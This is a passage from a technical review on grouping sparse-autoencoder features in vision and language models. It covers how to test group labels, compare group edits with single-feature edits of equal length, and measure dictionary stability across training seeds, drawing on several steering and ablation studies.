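|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat group | "Cats" | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.90 |
| Tabby feature | "Tabby cats" | 46 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 0.93 |
| Random group | "Everyday things" | 48 of 50 | 44 of 50 | 0.54 |

The random group's description fits nearly all its images, but it also fits nearly all the other images. The tabby feature scores slightly higher than the cat group, but a narrow feature is easier to describe, so this does not mean that grouping was a mistake. The study would also need to measure coverage on labelled images, where the cat group should do better than the tabby feature.

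Groups based on shared scenes need a further control, because a group that joins dogs and leashes could pass the test with the description "dogs on walks". The 100 images should include some that show only one of the two.

Such a study need not be expensive. Pach and colleagues paid two cents per answer, or about $60 for 3,000 answers. At that rate, three predictions for every pairing of 100 images with 300 groups or features would cost $1,800. Raters should probably earn more, though, and writing a description would take longer than making a prediction.

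## Whether changing a group changes the intended concept and nothing else

A group of features that people recognise as "cats" may be a poor way to control what the model says about cats. Reducing the group's activation should remove the cat from the model's answer without affecting the grammar or the description of other objects, such as a sofa or lamp. Testing this requires a comparison, because almost any large change to a model's activations will disturb its output, sometimes as intended.

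### How far a group edit moves the vector

As in the edits to Kandinsky's pictures, scaling the activations in a group $G$ by a factor $s$ adds $\sum_{j \in G} (s - 1)\, a_j d_j$ to the activation vector. Inactive features add nothing to this sum, so scaling can strengthen the representation of a cat that the model has already detected, but it can't add a cat to a picture without one. To add a concept, researchers instead choose how much of each feature's direction to add, often the same amount for all of them.

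A group edit adds up several changes, so it is usually larger than an edit to one member. If $m$ changes each have length 1 and every pair has a cosine similarity of $c$, their sum has length

$$L = \sqrt{m + m(m-1)\,c}$$

Ten changes of length 1 add up to a change of length 10 if they are parallel, 7.4 if every pair has a cosine of 0.5, and 3.2 if they are at right angles to each other.

This makes a simple comparison between a group and a single feature misleading. Suppose ablating a group removes the cat from 80% of captions, while ablating its best member removes it from 40%. The group may represent the concept better, or ablating it may just change the model's activations more. A fair test scales the single feature's change to the same length as the group's. For ablation, this means setting the feature below zero, which is a weakness of the test because the autoencoder never produces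 negative feature activations.

Comparisons between grouping methods need the same correction. Clustering by direction produces groups of features with high cosine similarity to each other, so editing one of these groups moves the activation vector further than editing a group of the same size whose features only fire together.

Some edits change many features at once. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) selects 50 features tied to what an image shows and 50 tied to what a model would predict from language, then strengthens the first set and suppresses the second. If those 100 changes each had length 1 and were at right angles to one another, their sum would have length 10. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) amplifies every feature active in the image as one group, decodes the result and subtracts the unamplified reconstruction, which gives the sum in the scaling formula.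 This method needs no labels because it doesn't single out a concept.

### Suppressing sets of features in CLIP

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, first measured how precisely single features control CLIP's output. They had CLIP match each image against 5,000 words and turned the results into probabilities. They then set one feature to a high value at every patch and computed the probabilities again. With $P_i(v)$ for the probability of word $v$ on image $i$ before the edit and $\tilde{P}_i(v)$ after it, the steerability of feature $f$ over $N$ images is

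$$S_f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_v \big(\tilde{P}_i(v) - P_i(v)\big)^2$$

If the edit moves nearly all the probability to one word that was unlikely before, the score is close to 1. If it spreads the probability evenly over ten such words, the score is about 0.1, which Joseph and colleagues used as the threshold. In a late layer, 1,322 of the 12,000 features they tested (11%) passed. About 100 moved all the probability to a single word.

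A similar share of the model's own units passed, but the autoencoder has 64 times as many features as the model has units. A sample of a quarter of the features gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 words, while a quarter of the units gave access to about 50. This helps someone who wants to steer towards many concepts, but the advantage comes from the number of features rather than from better control by each one.

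The score measures how concentrated a feature's effect is, but not whether the effect matches the feature's label, which the formula doesn't use. A feature that promoted "carrot" and "organization" equally would score as well as one that promoted two words for the same thing. A low score is also hard to interpret, because the right word may be missing from the list. Joseph and colleagues suggest that some features may work only together with others, which would be a reason to steer groups.

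The researchers ablated sets of features in three practical tests. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, hair colour can mislead CLIP about a person's gender. In Waterbirds and Waterbirds-100, the background can mislead it about the kind of bird. To find the features for the misleading attribute, the researchers compared each feature's average activation on images with and without that attribute, and kept every feature whose difference exceeded a threshold.

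They tuned the threshold on separate images, using two rules. Under the strict rule, they looked for gains in both overall accuracy and accuracy on the worst group, the kind of image CLIP classified least accurately. The relaxed rule allowed accuracy on the other groups to fall by up to 4%. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the best layer and autoencoder in each case.

| Test | No ablation | Chosen features | Random features | Model's own units |
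|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, strict | 77.8% | 81.1% | 77.8% | 78.9% |
| CelebA, relaxed | 77.8% | 86.7% | 78.9% | 80.6% |
| Waterbirds, strict | 22.4% | 24.6% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| Waterbirds, relaxed | 22.4% | 36.6% | 22.6% | 22.4% |

The relaxed gains are substantial, but the strict ones are small. The CelebA percentages are consistent with a worst group of 180 images, and if the group is that size, the strict gain is six images.

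The random control is also weaker than it looks, because typically only 300 to 700 of the 49,152 features fire on a patch. A random set therefore consists mostly of inactive features, and ablating them barely changes the vector. The control shows that ablating the chosen features has an effect, but not that they work better than other active features would.

The third test was a defence against typographic attacks, in which someone writes a word such as "tiger" on a picture to make CLIP misclassify it. Joseph and colleagues selected the features that fired more strongly on attacked images than on clean ones. They then added every feature whose direction had a cosine above 0.2 with one already selected, so the set was partly grouped by direction. That threshold is stricter than it sounds, because two random directions in CLIP's 768-dimensional space rarely have a cosine above 0.1.

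Ablating the final set of 495 features raised accuracy on three collections of attacked images from 66% to 72%, 63% to 67% and 54% to 79%. This is about as good as an existing defence that trains an extra input for CLIP's text encoder. Combining the two raised accuracy on the third collection to 88%.

Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by 0.7 percentage points, which is good evidence that the edit left object recognition intact. But ImageNet's categories are mostly objects, so this result does not show whether CLIP can still read a shop sign. The comparison also leaves out the original, unexpanded set of features, so it is unclear how much the added features helped.

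### Making a model decline to answer

A group can also control behaviour. Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, steer LLaVA-1.6 towards declining questions that an image cannot answer, using features inside its language model. They chose the features as follows:

1. Take 5,000 answerable questions about images, and make four unanswerable versions of each. One version pairs the question with the wrong image, one asks about an absent object, one contains a false premise, and one leaves the right answer off the list of options.
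2. Keep the unanswerable questions that the model correctly declined and the answerable ones that it got right.
3. Record each feature's activation at the end of the prompt, and rank features by how well they separate the two kinds of question.
4. Take the three features most associated with declining, $A$, and the three most associated with answering, $C$.

With $\bar{d}_j$ for a direction scaled to length 1, the edit at every position in the prompt is

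$$x' = x + g\,\alpha\Big(\sum_{j \in A} \bar{d}_j - \sum_{j \in C} \bar{d}_j\Big)$$

The strength $\alpha$ is fixed for each benchmark. The gate $g$ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the average activation of the three features for declining. The edit is therefore weaker when the model shows little sign that a question is unanswerable.

The main test was UNK-VQA, a benchmark that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. The harmonic mean in the last column is high only if both percentages are high.

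| Method | Answerable questions correct | Unanswerable questions declined | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 37.5% | 33.2% | 35.2 |
| Instruction to decline when unsure | 6.1% | 93.8% | 11.5 |
| Fixed bonus for the "Unanswerable" option | 31.2% | 43.3% | 36.3 |
| Steering raw activations, without an autoencoder | 33.1% | 45.2% | 38.2 |
| Steering the feature sets | 31.5% | 50.3% | 38.7 |

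Steering the feature sets made the model decline 17 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions, but accuracy on answerable ones fell by 6 points, about a sixth of its original level. Steering clearly affects more than the questions that call for caution. It is still more selective than the fixed bonus, which made the model decline 7 points fewer of the unanswerable questions at nearly the same accuracy on answerable ones.

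The advantage of feature sets over steering raw activations depends on the steering strength. At a lower strength, the feature sets gave 33.4% and 44.8%, almost the same as the raw method's results in the table. When both methods declined about half of the unanswerable questions, the feature sets kept 31.5% accuracy on the answerable ones, compared with 27.5% for the raw method.

Random features gave a harmonic mean of 35.6, barely above no steering. This is a better control than random ablation in CLIP, because adding a direction of length 1 moves the vector whether or not the feature was active. The chosen features may still produce a longer total change than random ones if their directions are similar. Using only the features for declining gave 38.2, and suppressing only those for answering gave 36.3, so most of the improvement came from the features for declining.

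Hasanov and colleagues considered sets of one, three and five features during tuning, but they don't report results for single features. It is therefore unknown whether the best feature alone, with a change of the same length, would have done as well as three.

A second benchmark, MM-UPD, pairs each question with an unanswerable version, and the model had to answer the first correctly and decline the second. Steering raised the average share of pairs handled correctly from 38.4% to 44.4%, compared with 38.1% for random features, and ordinary accuracy fell by only about 1 point. But rejecting answers to which the model gave a low probability raised the share to 48.1%. Steering did worst relative to that method when the right option was missing from the list. The features seem to respond mainly to mismatches between a question, its image and its options, a narrower concept than "the model should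 decline".

To check that the edit didn't just favour the word "Unanswerable", the researchers reworded that option in two ways. They report that the harmonic mean rose with both wordings. For "The image does not provide enough information", they list a rise from 34.8 to 38.4, but the harmonic mean calculated from their reported accuracies falls from 38.4 to 36.4. Unless those accuracies are misprints, the gain depends on the wording.

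### A label that does not predict the effect

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, tested whether a label based on what activates a feature also describes the effect of steering it. They used small text-only language models. Researchers often check a label by steering one feature at one strength. A steering grid instead covers a range of strengths and compares the feature with sets of features and with random directions.

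In Gemma-2-2B, the texts that most activated one feature suggested labeling it as AI self-disclaimers and comparisons with humans. It was typically active in sentences where the model says that, as an AI, it has no feelings. Moderately suppressing the feature reduced the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97% to 61%, as expected from the label. But it also raised the share of answers in which the model spoke as "we" from 6% to 100%, which nothing in the label suggested. The text stayed as varied as before, so this change was not a breakdown in the model's output.

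A feature with a similar label in Qwen3-1.7B behaved even less predictably. Strengthening it should have produced more disclaimers, but the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 88% to 34%, and the answers became contemplative in tone. However, 84 of those 96 answers repeated phrases.

The paper also shows how much the length of a change matters. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered three Qwen features at once, labeled as philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. They then counted words like "consciousness" in answers to unrelated requests, such as one for a tomato soup recipe.

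| Features strengthened | Amount per feature | Length of the change | Unrelated answers with philosophical words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy only | 500 | 500 | 0% |
| Philosophy only | 1,000 | 1,000 | 55.6% |
| All three | 500 | about 955 | 88.9% |

When each feature is changed by the same amount, the group seems to have an effect that the single feature can't produce at all. When the changes are similar in length, the group still outperforms the single feature, but by much less. Both of the larger edits also made the answers highly repetitive.

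Suppressing the three features together sometimes turned recipes and instructions into templates filled with invented codes. This happened in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 1 of 90 when suppressing the philosophy feature alone and 6 of 2,400 for random directions. The changes were of similar length in all three cases. Suppressing five other sets of three features, with the same combined length, produced no such templates in 360 answers. This is good evidence that the effect is specific to the group, although several of the other sets caused more looping or otherwise broken text.

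Changing a group was not always better than changing a single feature. In Llama-3.1-8B, suppressing three features broke 21% of unrelated answers, while suppressing one by the same amount broke none. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen made the single feature's change as large as the group's, it broke 12.5%, and the difference was no longer clear.

These examples don't show how often labels are misleading. A planned search through 50 Qwen features found no further cases that held up on inspection, probably because strong edits made that model repetitive anyway.

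### Groups named from their top images

A group's top images show what activates it at naturally occurring strengths. Steering often uses other strengths, and it changes every feature in the group, including those that contributed little to the top images. If a group is named "cats" because of its top images, researchers still need to test whether steering it changes the concept of cats and nothing else.

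Changing a group may affect more than the intended concept, or miss that concept entirely, because Ferrando and colleagues found background features that had been given animal explanations. A group labelled "birds" might contain features for branches, and turning it down could remove the tree and leave the bird. In InternVL3, their hybrid of steering and top images still gave animal explanations for 117 background features, almost as many as top images alone.

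Combining features might correct some of these errors if the members share a concept but have different side effects. It could also make them worse if most members carry the same unwanted background. The caption ablations in VisualScratchpad and the edits to Kandinsky's pictures suggest that changing some groups has the effect their names imply, but those examples don't include a comparison with other groups of the same size and effect length.

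### Controls for a convincing test

A test of a cat group should start from many pictures that contain a cat and several other things, without selecting the ones where the edit works. It then needs these controls:

- **Random groups of equal size and effect length.** Draw them from the features active on the same picture, with similar activations, and rescale each change to the length of the cat group's change. Random vectors are not enough. In Qwen, the five unrelated sets of features broke 23% of answers on average, compared with 8.5% for random directions of about the same length.
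- **The best single feature, at the same length.** This shows whether the group does more than its strongest member would with an equally large push.
- **The group with one member removed.** Repeat this for each member, and restore the original length each time. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also suppressed their three features in pairs, which left most recipes readable, but the pairs' changes were 18–27% shorter, so the milder effect may have come from the length.
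- **A count of unrelated changes.** List the other objects in each picture before the edit, then count how many disappear from the caption, change or appear for the first time. Check the quality of the text too, with a measure that catches recycled phrases. A standard check for loops found no broken answers in some edits that had reduced the variety of words to about a third of normal.

Each comparison should cover several strengths, since a group may work at one strength and damage the answer at another. The invented results below use one strength and 100 pictures, each showing a cat and four other objects. All the changes have the same length.

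| Edit | Cats missing from captions | Other objects missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cat group | 85 of 100 | 24 of 400 |
| Cat group without "whiskers" | 85 of 100 | 23 of 400 |
| Cat group without "Siamese" | 66 of 100 | 25 of 400 |
| "Cat" feature alone | 58 of 100 | 70 of 400 |
| Random group | 9 of 100 | 62 of 400 |

Here the group removes more cats than its strongest member does alone, and it damages the rest of the caption less. The "whiskers" feature adds nothing and could be left out, but without the "Siamese" feature 19 more cats remain. If those cats are all Siamese, the feature covers only that breed. If they include tabbies and black cats, it probably also represents part of the general cat concept.

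## Whether another autoencoder would yield the same groups

An autoencoder starts training from random weights. If two runs on the same model and images produce different groups, a group of cat features may reflect chance events in training rather than how the model represents cats. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. Only 30% of the features appeared in every run. TopK autoencoders depended more on the seed than ReLU ones, even at the same sparsity. They conclude that the features an autoencoder learns are a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

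### Matching two dictionaries

Features come out of training in an arbitrary order, so comparing two dictionaries means first pairing each feature in one with a feature in the other. The usual score is the average cosine similarity of the paired directions under the best possible one-to-one pairing $\pi$:

$$\text{stability}(D, D') = \max_{\pi} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \cos\big(d_j,\, d'_{\pi(j)}\big)$$

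The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying every possibility. Suppose the first dictionary has the features "cat" and "kitten", the second has X and Y, and their cosine similarities are:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Kitten | 0.85 | 0.20 |

Pairing the most similar features first matches "cat" with X and leaves "kitten" with Y, for an average similarity of 0.55. The Hungarian algorithm matches "cat" with Y and "kitten" with X, for an average of about 0.83.

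Two features can have similar directions but fire on different inputs, so *Beyond SAEs* adds a second score, the average correlation between the activations of paired features.

Both scores are lower when one dictionary splits a concept that the other represents with a single feature. If one run learns a "cat" feature and another learns "tabby" and "Siamese" features, one of those two has to pair with something unrelated, although both dictionaries cover cats. A low score can therefore mean that a concept is missing from one dictionary or that the two dictionaries divide it differently.

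### Common features return and rare ones do not

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five autoencoders, each with 4,096 features, on the same SigLIP2 embeddings with different seeds. The average stability between runs was 0.16. But the 512 features with the highest average activation account for about 99% of the total activation, and their stability was 0.92. If those 512 are still matched to the same features when all features are included, the other 3,584 have an average stability of about 0.05.

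Papadimitriou and colleagues found coherent rare features for yaks and for Valentine's Day hearts, while the common features included "red" and "two women". A feature that seldom fires contributes little to the reconstruction, so a second training run may not learn it. The yak feature's absence from a second run would be weak evidence that the model does not represent yaks. Average activation also depends on the pictures used, and a collection of wildlife photographs might make the yak feature common and stable.

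A group can contain both common and rare features. A cat group would probably keep its common "cat" feature after retraining but might lose a rare "Siamese" one. Ablating the new group could then work on most cats but fail on Siamese cats.

Papadimitriou and colleagues also varied the training data, using seven mixtures that ranged from five images per text to five texts per image. More images produced more image features, and more text produced more text features, but the features with the highest average activation stayed much the same. They show this with two-dimensional maps of the dictionaries but give no stability score. They changed only the proportions of images and text, so the test does not show what would happen with a different collection of photographs.

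### Solving for the activations of each input

An ordinary encoder computes all the activations in one pass, which is fast but imprecise. *Beyond SAEs* proposes that these errors also make the dictionary less stable, because training adjusts the directions to fit inaccurate activations. Its method, ConSDL, has no encoder and repeats three steps:

1. Hold the dictionary fixed and search, over 30 rounds, for the activations that best balance reconstruction error against a sparsity penalty for each input.
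2. Keep the features with non-zero activations and recompute their strengths without the penalty, which had made them too small.
3. Hold the activations fixed and adjust the directions to reduce the error, with an added penalty when features that fire on the same input have very similar directions.

The researchers compared ConSDL with six types of autoencoder on CLIP ViT-B/16, using ImageNet pictures and three seeds. The results below are for dictionaries of 12,288 features with about 128 active per vector.

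| Method | Similarity of directions | Correlation of activations |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| TopK | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Matryoshka | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| MP-SAE, which picks features one at a time | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| iSAE, a TopK variant built for stability | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| ConSDL | 0.78 | 0.74 |

ConSDL leads on both scores, although another test in the paper gives its activation correlation in this setting as 0.66. The Matryoshka autoencoder is the least stable, so someone who chooses it to reduce absorption may get a different dictionary after retraining.

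Dictionary size and sparsity also affect stability. With 3,072 features and 32 active, the TopK autoencoder's directions had a similarity of 0.80, compared with 0.56 in the table. A stability result therefore means little unless the autoencoder's settings are reported with it.

Near-duplicate features can also raise the score. Without the penalty on similar directions, ConSDL's similarity score rose from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of the 12,288 features were near-duplicates. Removing the duplicates brought the score back to 0.78.

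Features from ConSDL, the more stable method, can still need grouping. A "golden retriever" feature in a small ConSDL dictionary corresponds to six features in the large one, for details such as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. These six have cosine similarities of about 0.5 with each other and often fire on the same images. In the ReLU and TopK autoencoders, the retriever feature barely changes between the two sizes. Someone who wants one control for retrievers therefore has to combine more features when using ConSDL.

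ConSDL is more accurate than a TopK autoencoder, but training it on CLIP at this size takes about ten times as long per vector. The researchers tested only small models, so they do not know whether the improvement holds at larger scales.

### Stability as evidence about the model

Stability is stronger evidence for a set of features if stable features also tend to be correct. *Beyond SAEs* tests this on artificial data made from known directions, in 16 settings, because nobody knows the correct features in real models. Methods that agreed more across seeds also tended to recover the true directions better, with a correlation of 0.90. For activations, the correlation was 0.99.

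MP-SAE was an exception in the hardest setting, where its directions had a similarity of 0.60 across seeds but only 0.19 with the true ones. Different runs of one method share its biases and can repeat the same mistakes. If a group is stable across seeds, the random start doesn't explain it, but the autoencoder's design or the training images still might.

### One plane, two dictionaries

Groups could be more stable than their features if different runs divide the same subspace in different ways. As a simplified example, suppose a model represents hue in a plane, with red at 0°, yellow at 60°, green at 120°, cyan at 180°, blue at 240° and magenta at 300°. One run learns features for red, green and blue, and another learns yellow, cyan and magenta. Each dictionary can rebuild every hue exactly:

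| Vector | First dictionary | Second dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Red 1 | Yellow 1, magenta 1 |
| Yellow | Red 1, green 1 | Yellow 1 |
| Green | Green 1 | Yellow 1, cyan 1 |

Every feature is at least 60° from every feature in the other dictionary, so the best matching has a score of only 0.5. Yet both groups cover the same plane. To compare the groups as wholes, let the columns of $U$ and $V$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the two subspaces, each with $r$ dimensions. The overlap is

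$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{r}\,\lVert U^{\top} V \rVert_F^2$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. It is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones, so the two hue groups score 1.

For a picture of something yellow, ablating the whole group removes the same vector in either dictionary. Ablating a single active feature would leave red or green active in the first dictionary but remove yellow entirely in the second. Steering with groups could therefore be reproducible across dictionaries even when steering with single features is not.

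Large subspaces overlap by chance, by about $r/d$ on average when they span $r$ of $d$ dimensions. Random groups spanning 192 of CLIP's 768 dimensions would score 0.25, so a fair test needs groups of equal size. The grouping method also has to group the hue features together, and clustering by direction would probably fail to do so because they are 120° apart. Using couplings between firing patterns might work better. Bhalla and colleagues used these couplings to find features that share a continuous range.

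### What the clustering adds

Groups can also be less stable than features, because grouping has its own settings and random starts. In the earlier example of a cat on a sofa, a threshold of 5 on activation mass produced five groups, with "kitten" joined to "fur" because its activation was only 4. If a retrained autoencoder had the same six directions but gave "kitten" an activation of 5, the rule would allow six groups. Every feature would then stand alone, even though the two autoencoders' features matched perfectly.

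Cut-offs on co-activation can have the same effect. With a threshold of 0.1, a link that falls from 0.11 to 0.09 disappears, which can remove a whole branch from a tree of features.

The autoencoder's design also affects which features have similar directions. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, studied this with a measure they call effective interference:

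$$I_{ij} = \cos(d_i, d_j)\;\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]$$

Effective interference, like the bridge matrix, multiplies similarity of direction by co-activation, but both activations come from the same input. Two features with very similar directions have no effective interference if they never fire on the same input.

In the most constrained design studied, the encoder measures each feature along the same direction that the decoder uses to rebuild it, with no bias to correct the result. Suppose "fur" and "whiskers" should have activations of 2 and 3, and their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The encoder would measure "fur" as 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5. Training reduces such errors by pushing the directions of features that often fire together towards right angles. If the encoder has its own directions, it can measure "fur" along one that is perpendicular to the decoder's direction for "whiskers",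 so the decoder's directions for the two features can stay similar.

Costa and Tolooshams's experiments, mostly on the small language model Pythia-160M, fit this account. In the constrained design, features that often fired strongly together mostly had directions nearly at right angles to each other. When they added a bias, let the encoder's strength vary or gave the encoder separate directions, more of these pairs kept similar directions.

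If the same happens in CLIP, clustering by direction could join "fur" and "whiskers" in one autoencoder and separate them in another, even though both autoencoders describe the same vectors. ConSDL's penalty on similar directions raises the same problem. Costa and Tolooshams compared designs instead of seeds and did not test a vision-language model, so this is a prediction.

### What has been tested on groups

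*Beyond SAEs* includes a direct test of groups across seeds, on CLIP. The researchers clustered each dictionary by direction with k-means, matched the cluster centres between runs and measured their cosine similarity. They then compared the result with the agreement from simply rerunning k-means on the same dictionary. A score of 1 means that changing the seed alters the centres no more than rerunning the clustering does. ConSDL's scores were:

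| Features per group, on average | Agreement relative to rerunning k-means |
|---|---|
| 192 | 1.00 |
| 48 | 0.96 |
| 12 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.88 |

The larger groups are more stable, as expected if runs divide the same subspaces differently. Averaging could also produce this pattern, because the centre of 192 directions hardly moves when a few of them change. The small groups, where agreement was lowest, are probably the most likely to represent a concept such as "cat". The score also doesn't reflect instability in k-means itself. If rerunning the clustering already changes the groups a lot, a new autoencoder seed can change them just as much and still score 1.

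As a second check, the researchers used each of three ConSDL dictionaries to group the patches of one ImageNet photograph into regions. They compared the results using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical divisions and about 0 for chance agreement. The three comparisons gave 0.98, 0.98 and 0.97, and every run separated the handler, the animals and the background. But this check covered only one photograph and one method, and a TopK autoencoder might have done equally well. Regions can also match across runs when the features differ, because the clustering only requires patches of the same object to have similar activations within each run.

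Neither check covers groups based on co-activation or groups of features from a single photograph. To test those, researchers could train several autoencoders with different seeds, group each dictionary with the same settings, and compute every group's activation mass on new images. They could then match groups whose activation masses rise and fall together. This matching works even when no individual features match, as with the two sets of hues.

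Interpreting the correlation between matched groups would require three comparisons. Rerunning the grouping on one dictionary would show how much of the disagreement comes from the clustering. Correlating the best-matching single features would show whether grouping improves stability. Correlating random groups of the same size would show how much agreement comes from adding up many activations. Results for common and rare concepts should be separate, since an average weighted by activation would hide the loss of a rare concept such as "yak".

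Researchers could also ablate the same groups. If removing the matched cat group from each of two dictionaries deletes the cat from the same captions, differences in the groups' features matter little for steering. Repeating the test with autoencoders trained on different image collections would show whether the groups depend on the training images, which changing only the seed cannot show.
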